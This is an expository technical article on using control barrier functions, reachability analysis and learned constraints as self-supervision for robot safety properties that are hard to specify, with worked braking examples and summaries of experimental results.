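# Control-theoretic constraints as self-supervision for properties that are hard to specify

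## The problem and the control theory behind the method

Some of the behaviour people want from a robot is easier to recognise than to define. For example, a robot arm might have to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling any. It is easy to tell from a photograph whether there are sweets on the table, but nobody can write down the set of arm motions that make a spill inevitable. Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time, offers a partial solution. It has long had conditions that relate a machine's current actions to what can happen to it later. Researchers now use these conditions to train neural networks, so that a little human evidence about what is acceptable also provides information about which states and actions lead to unacceptable outcomes.

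In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) had a real robot arm pick up a bag of Skittles. Roboticists usually equate safety with avoiding collisions, which are easy to define because they occur when the distance between two bodies falls below some threshold. There is no such formula for a spill. The cameras cannot show where the sweets sit inside the bag, and even an engineer who knew the position of every sweet would need a model of how the gripper, soft bag, sweets and table push on one another.

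A hard-to-specify property is one that people can recognise or demonstrate but cannot write as a formula over the system's state. Properties are hard to specify for several reasons, which require different kinds of evidence. A spill has no formula but is visible, so people can label pictures of it. Sometimes there are no pictures of failure to label, and people can only offer examples of acceptable conduct. Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, work from such examples alone and acknowledge that safety in their method rests on the "demonstrator's subjectivity". Other properties vary from person to person. One passenger is comfortable with late, firm braking that makes another uneasy, and a data set from one demonstrator would hide that disagreement.

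### Failure, and the point after which it is certain

The state of a system is what we need to know about it now to work out what it can do next. For a car heading straight at a wall, the distance d to the wall and the speed v are enough. The dynamics describe how an action changes the state, and a policy is the rule that picks the action.

The failure set contains the states in which the unwanted thing has already happened, such as sweets spilled on the table or a vehicle that has hit a wall. The unsafe set contains those states and every state from which the system will fail no matter what it does. It is also called the backward reachable tube, because one finds it by working backwards from failure.

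Suppose the car is 10 m from the wall, moving at 12 m/s, and can brake at up to 6 m/s². A car that brakes at rate a from speed v travels v²/(2a) before it stops, which here is 12 m, so a collision is already unavoidable. Even with the brakes fully on, the car hits the wall about 1.2 seconds later at nearly 5 m/s. A photograph taken at the start of those 1.2 seconds would show an undamaged car on an open road, and a person asked to label it for collisions would correctly answer that there was none.

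The dynamics determine the width of the gap between the two sets. *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of a robotics textbook, describes a region that grows with the square of the speed, as the stopping distance does here. It also notes that the gap vanishes for driftless systems, which can stop instantly. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) illustrate the same effect for a car on a race track. As the car's speed rises, the region from which it can stay on the track shrinks inward from the edges.

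The boundary also depends on assumptions about the world. If the road may be wet and the brakes can then manage only 4 m/s², a car at 10 m/s needs 12.5 m to stop, and a state that was safe on a dry road becomes unsafe. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) models such uncertainty as a game in which the controller steers away from failure while a worst-case disturbance pushes towards it. "Unavoidable" normally means that even the best available action cannot prevent failure. But for a robot that follows one fixed motion rule, *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) counts as unsafe any state from which that rule leads to a collision, even if another controller could have avoided it.

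### Barrier functions

Showing directly that a car will never hit a wall would require examining all its possible futures. Control theorists avoid this by using forward invariance. A set is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it stays inside it, so if the set contains no failures, a system that starts there never fails. To prove invariance without tracing every path, they use a certificate, a function whose properties at each state together prove something about whole trajectories.

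The classic certificate is the Lyapunov function, which is zero at a target state, positive everywhere else, and decreases at every other state under a suitable controller. This decrease guarantees that the system settles at the target, which can therefore be shown without computing the system's trajectory.

A Lyapunov function is about arriving somewhere, and a barrier function is about never leaving. In the notation of Castañeda and colleagues, a function B of the state x is a control barrier function for a safe set if:

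1. B(x) ≥ 0 at every state in the safe set;
2. B(x) < 0 at every state outside it;
3. at every state some available action gives dB/dt ≥ −γ(B(x)), where γ is a strictly increasing function with γ(0) = 0.

The first two conditions define the boundary of the safe set, and the third limits how fast the system may approach it. B may fall quickly while it is large, more slowly as it shrinks, and not at all once it reaches zero. The formal definition requires the third condition everywhere, but Castañeda and colleagues note that it only needs to hold inside the safe set for some policy to be able to keep the system there. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the requirement at the boundary to Mitio Nagumo's work in the 1940s. The modern version extends that requirement to the interior.

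For the car, the natural barrier is

B = d − v²/(2a),

the distance that would be left over after the hardest possible stop. At 10 m and 10 m/s this is 10 − 100/12, or 1.67 m. If the car brakes at rate b, then B changes at the rate dB/dt = −v(1 − b/a). Now take the simplest choice of γ, which makes the third condition dB/dt ≥ −B. Coasting (b = 0) gives dB/dt = −10, far below the permitted −1.67, so the condition forbids it. Solving −10(1 − b/6) ≥ −1.67 for b gives 5 m/s² as the gentlest permitted braking.

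The same sum at other speeds, always 10 m from the wall:

| Speed | Stopping distance | B | What dB/dt ≥ −B permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.08 m | 7.92 | Anything up to accelerating at 3.5 m/s² |
| 8 m/s | 5.33 m | 4.67 | Braking at 2.5 m/s² or harder |
| 10 m/s | 8.33 m | 1.67 | Braking at 5 m/s² or harder |
| 12 m/s | 12 m | −2 | Nothing: full braking gives dB/dt = 0, and the condition needs +2 |

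A car that always brakes as gently as the condition allows loses about 63% of its remaining B every second, so B never reaches zero and the car never touches the wall.

Some earlier definitions required, in effect, that B never fall, which Ames and colleagues call stronger than necessary. When the car is moving, the rate −v(1 − b/a) is non-negative only if b equals a, so the car would have to brake at full force even with the wall a kilometre away.

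The choice of γ deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. Physics fixes B in this example, but γ is a design choice. With γ(B) = 6B, the car at 10 m/s could have coasted for a moment and still never hit the wall. The two choices of γ differ in conservatism, the degree to which a constraint forbids safe actions, and the invariance proof gives no reason to prefer either. Ames and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, any bounded, closed set that some controller can keep invariant has a barrier function. The framework therefore need not rule out a safe region, but a particular barrier function or γ can still be needlessly strict.

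Although "not in the wall" means d ≥ 0, d itself can't serve as the barrier B, because brakes have limits and no controller can keep every state with d ≥ 0 out of the wall. Ames and colleagues give a general way to construct B. They fix an evasive manoeuvre, follow it forward from each state, and define B as the lowest value that the original quantity, here d, takes along the way. With full braking as the manoeuvre, this gives exactly d − v²/(2a). If the manoeuvre brakes at only 4 m/s², the result is the wet-road barrier even on a dry road, and it excludes states from which the car could easily have stopped.

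### Margin, value and filter

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the other tool that matters here, starts from failure and lets the mathematics find the safe set. Its input is a margin function ℓ, which is negative exactly on the failure set. For the car, ℓ = d will do. Its output is the safety value function V, the lowest margin the system will ever reach from a state if it acts as safely as it can. When time moves in steps and the dynamics take state s and action a to the next state f(s, a), V satisfies

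V(s) = min { ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }.

In words, the worst moment still to come is either the present one or the worst moment after the best next action. The recursion carries information backwards from failures to the states that precede them. If V(s) is negative, the state s is unsafe, even if ℓ(s) is still well above zero. For example, at 10 m and 12 m/s, the car has a margin ℓ of 10 but a value V of −2.

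V and B are the same function in this example, but in general they differ. Wang and colleagues explain that V is the unique solution of an optimisation problem and marks out the largest possible safe set, whereas B can be any function that meets the barrier conditions, and many such functions mark out a smaller safe set than necessary.

For hard-to-specify properties, a more important difference may be that a margin function needs only a judgement about the present, such as whether the sweets have spilled, while a "safe" label for a barrier function is a claim about the future. Someone looking at a picture of a bag in mid-lift can see that nothing has fallen out yet, but usually cannot tell whether a spill is still avoidable. Wang and colleagues list the difficulty of getting such labels as one of the problems with learned barrier functions. Castañeda and colleagues leave it to whoever supplies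 the demonstrations to ensure that they contain no state from which the system is bound to fail, even if it has not failed yet.

Either function can drive a safety filter, a component that passes a policy's action if it is judged safe and otherwise changes or replaces it. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, compare theirs to a driver-assistance system that can overrule either a student driver or a learning algorithm. Suppose the driver of the car at 10 m/s keeps her foot off the brake. A filter built on the barrier condition above picks the permitted action closest to hers, which is braking at 5 m/s². A filter that switches on the sign of V does not intervene for another sixth of a second, until V reaches zero, and then brakes at the full 6 m/s². Wang and colleagues describe the switching kind as less restrictive in principle, but warn that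 it can make a system jerk back and forth when the policy keeps pushing it to the boundary.

### From a condition at every state to a penalty at sampled states

The car has two state variables and a textbook formula for V. For systems without a formula, the traditional way to compute V is to lay a grid over the state space, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables. This makes the method infeasible for a robot that sees its surroundings through cameras. Researchers therefore represent V with a neural network and train it to satisfy the conditions. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022) surveys this work, covering neural versions of both Lyapunov and barrier functions.

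The central step, as described in *Constructive Learning for Agile Underactuated Control* (Jimenez Rodriguez, 2026), is to reduce stability and safety, which are properties of whole trajectories, to conditions at single states. One can then sample states, measure how badly the network violates the condition at each, and adjust the network to shrink the violation, without running the system forward.

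For a barrier function the violation at one state, under one action, is

max { 0, −γ(B) − dB/dt },

which is zero wherever the condition holds. Averaged over the samples, it becomes a penalty that ordinary training can minimise. This is self-supervision: the training signal comes from the data and a consistency condition, with no human label for each example.

For example, suppose the network's first candidate barrier for the car is B = d. Braking immediately changes speed but not distance, so dB/dt = −v whatever the driver does. With γ(B) = B, the violation is v − d whenever that is positive, so at 2 m and 10 m/s it is 8. This value comes from the mismatch between the candidate and the dynamics, without any label marking the state as dangerous. One way to remove the violation is to subtract from d a term that grows with speed, as the correct barrier does.

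But a network that outputs B = 5 at every state has zero penalty, because dB/dt = 0 and the condition holds everywhere. This network would treat the inside of the wall as safe. The consistency condition does not determine that walls or spills are bad, so somebody has to supply states where B should be negative, or a procedure for generating them. Training losses for barrier functions therefore add terms that constrain B on examples of safe and unsafe states. In the reachability version, the margin function provides this information. The mathematics then extends people's judgements about some states to the states that lead to them.

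The samples are the other weak point. If every sampled state came from a cautious driver who never exceeded 1 m/s for each metre of distance left, v − d would never be positive. The faulty guess B = d would then incur zero penalty, even though it calls a car at 2 m and 10 m/s safe. Jimenez Rodriguez notes that the global guarantee follows if the condition holds throughout the relevant region, and that a low average over samples does not establish this. To obtain a certificate for a small self-balancing vehicle, he and his co-authors checked the trained network separately, with a method that bounds its behaviour between the sampled points. Without such a check, training supports a weaker claim than a barrier function is meant to provide, closer to the ordinary statistical result that violations are rare on states like those sampled.

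The penalty is also not always easy to reduce. For reachability, the violation is how far a network is from satisfying the equation for V or its continuous-time counterpart. In a race-track example with five state variables, Wang and colleagues computed this violation at 16,000 sampled points for every training step, and used 4,000 more to hold the network to the margin function. They still describe training on this signal alone as challenging, and recent methods add solutions from a conventional planner as training targets. Producing these targets requires computation and a model of the system good enough to plan with, but no human labels.

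For the bag of sweets, even that model has to be learned from data. Nakamura and colleagues learned the margin function from hand-labelled images and the dynamics from recordings of the arm in motion. Any condition computed from these can test only whether the function being trained agrees with the learned dynamics and margin function. The penalty can reach zero even if the labels are wrong or the recordings miss some way of tipping the bag.

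## Choosing the evidence that stands in for a written rule

As the constant function B = 5 showed, a network can satisfy the barrier condition everywhere and still treat the inside of a wall as safe. Banning constant functions would not help much. For the braking car, take

B = d − v²/(2a) − k

for any fixed number k. Since k never changes, dB/dt is still −v(1 − b/a), full braking still brings it to zero, and the condition holds wherever B ≥ 0. With k = 3 the car always stops at least 3 m short of the wall. With k = −2 it may run 2 m past the point d = 0. Both sets are forward invariant. The equations are the same whether d = 0 is a brick wall, a painted line or the bumper of a car whose driver gets nervous at 3 m, so only evidence about what people object to can settle k.

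In training, this evidence usually enters as labels. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, penalise the network whenever B is positive at a state labelled unsafe. The constant function then costs at least 5 for every such state, before weighting. The labels have to come from somewhere, and the possible sources differ in what they demand of people:

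| Evidence | What people have to do | What the method assumes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe demonstrations | Perform the task acceptably, often many times | The demonstrators had a reason to avoid whatever they avoided | Whether an unvisited state is forbidden or just unused |
| Labelled failures | Let failures happen, or find recordings of them, and mark them | The examples cover the ways of failing | Which earlier states lead to failure |
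| Corrections during use | Watch the robot and push it in time | The pushes point towards safety on average | Any boundary the robot never came near |

Labelled failures, as in the Skittles experiment, are the most direct of these kinds of evidence. Collecting them requires the robot to fail first, which is acceptable when it spills sweets but not when it is carrying passengers.

### How safe behaviour shows what is unsafe

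Examples of good conduct can reveal what is bad if we assume that the demonstrator was pursuing some objective. In *Safely Integrating Perception, Planning, and Control for Robust Learning-Based Robot Autonomy*, Chou reasons that if the demonstrator chose the best acceptable trajectory, every trajectory that does better on the same objective must break the unknown rule. Suppose a person takes nine seconds to carry a full cup to a table when she could get it there in three. If she was trying to be quick, something must be wrong with all the three-second motions.

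This does not identify what is wrong with them, since the speed, the tilt of the cup and the sharp turn at the corner would each explain the nine seconds. Chou notes that many constraints can usually explain the same demonstrations, and that a robot which obeys all of them is too cautious. He instead keeps a probability for each candidate constraint and updates it as the robot gathers data. The inference also fails if the person was not in a hurry, because the method will then learn a prohibition that nobody intended.

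Inverse constraint learning infers a constraint from safe demonstrations and the reward that the demonstrator was pursuing. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) divides the field into two traditions. Inverse optimal control uses the mathematical conditions for an optimum. If a small change to the demonstrated path would have earned more reward and the demonstrator did not make it, a constraint must be active at that point. This method needs little data, but it typically requires known equations of motion and a known form for the constraint. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning requires neither, but it repeatedly trains policies by trial and error, which takes a lot of computation and can break the rule being learned.

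Zhang and colleagues try to avoid both problems. They fit a model of the dynamics to the demonstrations, use it to generate nearby trajectories that would have earned more reward, and treat these as examples of what the constraint forbids, so no robot has to carry them out. In simulation, they report better constraint recovery and safer policies than existing offline methods, whose data can include rule-breaking behaviour. But the negative examples are only as reliable as the learned dynamics, and the main method assumes the reward is known.

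*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes a method that trains a policy without trying to recover the constraint. The method estimates how safe states are, including states away from the demonstrated paths, and trains the policy on those estimates.

### What inverse constraint learning recovers

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under ideal conditions, inverse constraint learning finds the unsafe set. Given recordings of drivers who avoid a wall, it finds every state from which they could not have avoided the wall, rather than the wall itself.

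The algorithm begins with no constraint and trains a policy purely for reward. It then trains a classifier to distinguish the states this policy visits from the states the expert visits. It forbids states that the policy visits but the expert does not, then repeats the process with a policy that respects the new constraint.

1. A policy that enters the unsafe set goes on to fail, by the definition of that set. So a policy that never fails never enters the unsafe set.
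2. The failure set lies inside the unsafe set. So a policy that stays out of the unsafe set never fails.
3. "Avoid failure" and "avoid the unsafe set" therefore permit exactly the same policies, and the best permitted policy is the same under either rule. Demonstrations of optimal behaviour can't show which of the two rules the expert had in mind.
4. The best possible classifier assigns each state the score log(ρ_L/ρ_E), where ρ_L is how often the reward-only policy visits the state and ρ_E is how often the expert does. The proof gives both policies a bonus for randomness, so that the first has some chance of visiting every state and the expert has some chance of visiting every state outside the unsafe set. The score is finite wherever the expert goes and infinite in the unsafe set.

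In the earlier car example, being 10 m from the wall at 12 m/s gets the same infinite score as being at the wall, because a careful driver is never in that state.

Two of these steps are weaker in practice than in theory. Qadri and colleagues define the unsafe set against a worst-case disturbance, such as a gust of wind at the worst moment. On a calm day, an expert could cross part of that set without harm, so the recordings could include "unsafe" states. The larger problem is that experts do not visit every safe state, and an unvisited safe state gets the same infinite score as a fatal one. Qadri and colleagues point out that demonstrations of many different tasks reduce this problem because together they cover more of the safe region.

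Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated robot with a position and a heading that had to get past a circular obstacle. One version had strong control over its speed and turning, and the other had about half as much. About 200 expert demonstrations, with different starts and goals, came from policies that the researchers had trained with full knowledge of the obstacle. The researchers also computed the true unsafe sets on a grid of 200 × 200 × 200 points. The learned constraints resembled these sets, and the less agile robot's was visibly larger. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to the demonstrations' limited coverage. They could not easily add more tasks because each one required training a full policy.

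They also suggest that this had gone unnoticed because earlier experiments tended to use agile systems. When a system can stop or turn almost at once, the unsafe set and the failure set are nearly the same.

### Moving the constraint to another robot

Changing the car changes the set of unsafe states, even if the wall stays where it is. Suppose the demonstrations came from a car that could brake at only 4 m/s². At 10 m/s, the learned constraint keeps it at least 12.5 m from the wall. If we apply this constraint to a car that brakes at 6 m/s², that car will stay more than 4 m further back than it needs to at that speed. Qadri and colleagues show that we should expect this excess caution when a constraint is transferred from a sluggish system to an agile one. In the worst case, no policy can do the task while satisfying the transferred constraint.

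If the demonstrator was so agile that its unsafe set was just the failure set, the constraint transfers well, because the new robot's own unsafe set can be worked out during training. Qadri and colleagues also expect excess caution when a constraint goes from a moderately agile robot to a sluggish one, but this doesn't seem to follow from their assumptions. They assume the sluggish robot's unsafe set contains the moderately agile robot's. The sluggish robot must stay out of its own unsafe set anyway, which also keeps it out of the smaller one, so the transferred constraint doesn't restrict it further.

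When a constraint is transferred to a car with weaker brakes, the main danger is using it as a ready-made filter. A constraint learned from a car that brakes at 6 m/s² accepts a speed of 10 m/s at 9 m from the wall, but a car that brakes at 4 m/s² will crash from there. The constraint is adequate only if the new policy is trained, under the new dynamics, never to enter the forbidden set.

To recover the failure set, Qadri and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations from systems with different dynamics and keeping only the states that every learned constraint forbids. When the unsafe sets are nested, as in the car example, this intersection is the smallest of them. So the approach needs at least one very agile demonstrator, and adding less agile ones doesn't change the result.

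### Labels for a neural barrier function

Recovering the unsafe set is convenient for someone who wants a barrier function for one particular robot, because it supplies the "safe" labels that people find hard to give.

Yang and Sibai build on this with a method that needs the demonstrations, the system's dynamics and a reference controller that does the task without regard for safety. In each round, they run the reference controller in simulation, use the current learned constraint to label the states it visits, and train a barrier function on the labels. They then run the controller again with the barrier function as a safety filter. If it visits states that the expert does not, they shift the learned constraint towards labelling those states "unsafe" in the next round. To save time in the main experiments, they replace the barrier function in all but the last round with a search over a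 grid of possible actions.

They compared the result with a barrier function trained on the same kind of data with true labels, and with two methods that use safe demonstrations and generate their own contrastive samples. One of these, ROCBF, labels states at the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe. The entries below are collision and success rates, in per cent.

| Simulated task | Yang and Sibai | True labels | ROCBF |
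|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot passing an obstacle | 0.0 / 80.6 | 0.0 / 86.2 | 0.0 / 9.8 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 | 5.0 / 95.0 |
| Car at constant speed | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 | 69.3 / 6.4 |
| Quadrotor | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 | 75.0 / 0.0 |

The other method, from Castañeda and colleagues, had collisions in 2.8% of pendulum runs and 65.7% of quadrotor runs. Yang and Sibai attribute its problems in small state spaces to artificial unsafe states that overlap with demonstrated safe ones, and expect this overlap to matter less in larger state spaces.

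The learned labels work nearly as well as true ones on the pendulum and the car, but clearly worse on the quadrotor. The grid shortcut causes part of that gap. Without it, training took about a quarter longer and quadrotor collisions fell to 9.3%, which is still about six times the rate with true labels.

A less obvious difficulty is choosing the threshold above which a state counts as unsafe. Yang and Sibai report that performance is highly sensitive to it, and they used values from 0.3 to 0.6 depending on the task. They recommend trying several values and keeping the one that does best on validation data. That is easy when a simulator can count collisions. For tailgating, one of their examples of a failure that is hard to specify, a person would have to judge every validation run, so the method would again need labelled failures. All four tests used failure sets that the researchers could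 write down, and controllers supplied the demonstrations.

In *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a robot uses similar reasoning to infer other robots' constraints from their safety-filtered actions, then uses those constraints to coordinate without a communication channel. The paper proves that the inference converges, gives sufficient conditions for it to work, and tests it on four-legged robots.

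### Demonstrations with unknown rewards

Recordings of everyday driving rarely include each driver's goal, which might be to make up time, save fuel or turn left. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that one can still infer a safe set if the rule limits totals over a whole run and the relevant quantities are known.

Each driving policy has a list of features, each one the expected total of some quantity, with later moments counting for less. Suppose driver A averages 2 hard brakes and 10 seconds of close following per trip, and driver B averages 6 and 2. A rule limits a weighted sum of the features. If both drivers satisfy the rule, so does anyone who averages 4 hard brakes and 6 seconds of close following, because that is the midpoint between them. The same holds for every weighted average of the demonstrated policies,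 so the set of all these averages, called the convex hull, is safe regardless of what the drivers wanted or how well they achieved it.

The method rejects every policy outside the hull. A driver with 2 hard brakes and 2 seconds of close following looks better than both A and B, but the method rejects her because it has no information that hard brakes are bad. A and B would also satisfy a rule requiring a combined total of at least 8, which she would break. Lindner and colleagues prove that for any policy outside the hull, some rewards and constraints fit all the demonstrations and make that policy unsafe. The hull is therefore the largest set of policies that the demonstrations can guarantee are safe.

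Lindner and colleagues prove that a more obvious approach, inferring a reward from the demonstrations with the rule included as a penalty, can fail. Some constrained problems have only randomised solutions, such as taking a risky shortcut on one trip in five, whereas any reward without constraints has a best policy that is not random. Even when the rewards are known, there may be no single penalty that explains two tasks. In a simulated four-way junction, policies from inferred rewards usually avoided crashes, which would have hurt performance anyway, but ignored speed limits and following distances when these conflicted with the goal.

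Their own method stayed safe in the same tests, both when it learned from left and right turns and then had to drive straight on, and when it learned among defensive drivers and then faced aggressive ones. It needed around 200 demonstrations to perform well. When the optimiser could not find a policy inside the hull, the car defaulted to standing still before the junction, which was safe but meant it never crossed.

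The feature list makes this method less useful for properties that are hard to specify. In the driving test, the list already included indicators for crashing and leaving the street, so people had written much of the rule before any learning started. The constraint also limits only an average, so unless the limit is zero, a policy can satisfy it and still occasionally do what a barrier function is meant to exclude.

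### Corrections during use

Demonstrating a whole task well can be difficult, particularly with a robot arm that has many joints. It is easier to watch the robot and give corrections such as "lower". In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) learn a constraint from the direction of these corrections and ignore their size.

Their robot uses model predictive control, or MPC: it plans a short stretch ahead, carries out the first action and plans again. Every plan has to satisfy a constraint of the form

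φ₀ + θ₁φ₁ + … + θᵣφᵣ ≤ 0,

in which engineers choose the features φ and the corrections determine the r weights θ. The method makes two assumptions about people. They correct a robot before it does something unacceptable, since steering a crashed car is pointless. And on average their pushes improve a combined score of task cost and distance from their own safety boundary, with the boundary counting for more as the robot gets closer to it.

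Each assumption turns a correction into a linear inequality on the weights. With two weights, the candidates can be pictured as points in a square. The robot acts on a guess near the middle, the person pushes it, and the push defines a line through that guess. The method discards all the candidates on the side of the line that is inconsistent with the push. Xie and colleagues choose each guess as the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining region, so every correction removes at least 1/r of that region's volume.

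This gives a limit on how many corrections a person can need. If the weights acceptable to the person include a ball of radius ρ, and the initial box of candidates contains that ball, the method succeeds within

K = ln(τρʳ / V) / ln(1 − 1/r)

corrections, rounded up, where V is the volume of the box and τ the volume of a ball of radius 1 in r dimensions. In a pendulum example with two weights, a box 8 units wide and ρ = 0.02, Xie and colleagues give the value as 17.28. They seem to have left out τ, which is π in two dimensions, and with it the formula gives 15.6. Simulated corrections needed 11.8 on average, while a method that also used the size of each correction needed about 240.

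The bound rises quickly with the number of weights. For ten weights with the same box width and tolerance, it is 560. Fewer corrections may be needed in practice. A simulated arm with five weights needed 25 to 30, while the bound was 69.

If the box does not contain the person's weights, the guesses move to its edge, and the method reports that it cannot represent what the person wants. In a pendulum test with a box that was too small, the method stopped after the seventh correction.

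Fifteen students then tried the method. In two simulated games, they taught a drone to fly through a gate and a robot arm to reach through a slot. The success rate was 89.3% in both, with about 16 corrections per successful trial. In a third study they pushed a real arm by hand until it could pour water into a sink while moving past it. This succeeded in 84.0% of trials, with 6.9 corrections on average.

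The pouring task is similar to the bag of sweets. Xie and colleagues found it hard to express the constraint in terms of the water, so they defined it in terms of the arm's pose, and the students had to show which poses cause spills by pushing the arm. But a trial counted as a success if more than 50 g of water reached the sink, so the 84% measures how often the robot poured enough and could include runs that also spilled water on the floor.

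Most failures in the user studies came from corrections in the wrong direction, which can permanently discard the correct weights. Xie and colleagues suggest having each correction discard slightly less, or screening out suspicious corrections, but leave both to future work. The learned constraint also covers only situations the robot encountered. All the drone's targets were above the gate, so people mostly corrected it near the top edge, and the constraint they taught would not keep it from hitting the bottom edge.

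### Matching the evidence to the property

Labelled failures are the best choice when a failure is visible and does little harm, as with spilled sweets. The labels describe the failure set itself, so they remain valid when the robot changes, as long as its cameras still show the same thing. A constraint learned from demonstrations would have to be relearned or carefully converted for the new robot.

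When failures are too dangerous to collect, only safe demonstrations remain as evidence. If the demonstrators' goal is known, inverse constraint learning can turn the demonstrations into labels for the unsafe set of that particular system. If the goal is unknown, the convex hull of the demonstrations can be used instead, provided that someone can list the features that matter.

Pooled demonstrations are a poor choice for properties that vary between people, such as a comfortable following distance. Under the visit-counting argument of Qadri and colleagues, a state looks acceptable once any demonstrator has visited it, so the boldest driver determines the limit for everyone. Corrections from the eventual user avoid this problem, and a handful may be enough if the constraint has few weights. If the user also drives, her own steering and braking can supply the limits.

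## Training a barrier function from safe demonstrations

Inverse constraint learning requires knowing what the demonstrators were trying to achieve. When recordings show only that people drove acceptably, a cruder approach is to treat whatever the recordings cover as safe and everything else as unsafe. Castañeda and colleagues train a barrier function on this assumption. They call it an in-distribution barrier function because its safe set is meant to be the region that the training data cover. The demonstrations can come from different tasks, and the demonstrators need not have been good at them. The method learns from camera images and the recorded actions, so it needs no equations of motion or list of state variables.

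Castaneda Garcia-Rozas (2023) devotes the sixth chapter of the dissertation *Safe Control of Robotic Systems under Uncertainty* to the same method, presenting it as a way to bring control theory into deep learning when engineers know nothing about the system's structure.

### From recordings to a filter

First, an encoder network compresses each image into a latent state, because a 64 × 64 colour image contains 12,288 numbers, too many for a barrier function to handle directly. In one experiment, the latent state has only three numbers. The encoder also receives the previous latent state and action, so it can capture information that a single image does not show, such as speed. A second network reconstructs the image from the latent state, and training penalises differences from the original, which discourages the encoder from discarding visible information.

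Alongside the encoder, Castañeda and colleagues train a model of how the latent state x changes under an action u:

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u.

Here f is the motion that happens without any action, and g is the effect of the action. The model is control-affine, meaning that doubling the action doubles its effect. To fit f and g, they cut the recordings into short pieces, run the model forward from the start of each piece using the recorded actions, and compare the predictions with the camera footage.

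Next, a network called a behaviour-cloning model estimates how likely the demonstrators are to take each action in each state. At a recorded state, the method draws random candidate actions, keeps those whose estimated likelihood falls below a threshold, and uses the dynamics model to predict where each would lead after one time step. These predicted states are the contrastive samples, the artificial negative examples used in place of recorded failures.

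For example, suppose a careful driver is 8.4 m from a wall and approaching it at 10 m/s. She needs 8.33 m to stop, so she brakes fully. Coasting is therefore an unlikely action, and 0.05 seconds of it would leave the car 7.9 m from the wall at the same speed, too close to stop. The method correctly labels that state unsafe without requiring a crash or a hand-labeled image.

This step has a weakness because the dynamics model learned from actions people took, but the contrastive samples depend on its predictions for actions they avoided. The model's control-affine form helps if the real system is also control-affine, because the effect of gentle steering then determines the effect of hard steering. Predicting only one step limits the error too. Castañeda and colleagues also do this to keep negative examples close to the real data, where they are more useful for training.

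The barrier network B then learns from a loss with three terms:

L = w₁ · mean of [ε₁ − B]⁺ over recorded states
 + w₂ · mean of [ε₂ + B]⁺ over contrastive samples
 + w₃ · mean of [ε₃ − (dB/dt + γ(B))]⁺ over recorded states and actions.

The notation [z]⁺ means z if z is positive and zero otherwise. The weights w set the importance of each term, and the small positive margins ε require each condition to hold by at least that margin.

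Set ε₁ and ε₂ to 0.1, ε₃ to 0.02 and the weights to 1, and let γ(B) = B. Suppose that at some point in training B is 0.05 at a recorded state and would fall at 0.4 per second under the recorded action, while B is 0.2 at a contrastive sample. The terms are:

- recorded state: 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05
- contrastive sample: 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.30
- barrier condition: 0.02 − (−0.4 + 0.05) = 0.37

The total is 0.72. To bring the first two terms to zero, training has to raise B to 0.1 at the recorded state and lower it to −0.1 at the contrastive sample. The second term also rules out the constant function B = 5.

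The third term is the largest because the recorded action makes B fall eight times as fast as the barrier condition allows. The demonstrator is safe by assumption, so B must be wrong. Training can correct B by raising its value at that state or by making it change more gently along the recorded path. Some earlier methods imposed the condition for the actions of a single policy. Castañeda and colleagues impose it for every recorded action, so that the finished filter permits as many of the demonstrators' actions as possible.

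The barrier condition does less here than the recursion for the safety value function V. It applies only along safe recordings, and mainly prevents B from ruling out the recorded behavior. Most of the foresight comes from the demonstrators, who avoid states from which they could not recover.

In use, the filter encodes the latest image and looks for the action closest to the policy's own choice u_ref:

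minimise ‖u − u_ref‖² subject to dB/dt + γ(B) ≥ 0.

Because the dynamics are control-affine, dB/dt is linear in u. This makes the problem a quadratic program, which computers can solve very quickly. Suppose B is 0.05 and the policy's action would make it fall at 0.4 per second. dB/dt is then 0.35 too low to meet the condition. If each unit of steering adds 0.7 to dB/dt, the filter adds half a unit of steering. The whole calculation, including the neural networks, took less than 5 milliseconds in both experiments.

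### Two simulated tests

In the first experiment, a round robot with a radius of 1 m moved in a 10 × 10 m room with a square obstacle in the middle and a camera overhead. Castañeda and colleagues generated 5,000 two-second recordings by applying random actions. The policy to be filtered headed straight for its goal, even if the obstacle was in the way.

In the second, a car drove around a square corridor with a forward-facing camera. The researchers drove it themselves to collect 450 five-second recordings, about 38 minutes in total. The policy only drove forward at 3.5 m/s, so without a filter the car would hit the wall at the first corner.

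They compared their filter with two others that try to keep a system close to its training data. The likelihood filter accepts only actions to which the behaviour-cloning model assigns a high enough likelihood. The ensemble filter uses several separately trained dynamics models and accepts only actions for which their predictions are roughly the same. Both filters searched 200 random actions for the best one, and each was tried at three thresholds. The intervention score is the sum of the squared differences between the policy's actions and the filtered ones.

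| Filter | Navigation: time in collision | Navigation: intervention | Driving: time in collision | Driving: intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.72% | 0 | 81.00% | 0 |
| In-distribution barrier | 0.28% | 109.2 | 1.56% | 278.1 |
| Likelihood, loosest | 35.60% | 85.6 | 21.94% | 713.8 |
| Likelihood, strictest | 2.48% | 189.1 | 8.78% | 750.8 |
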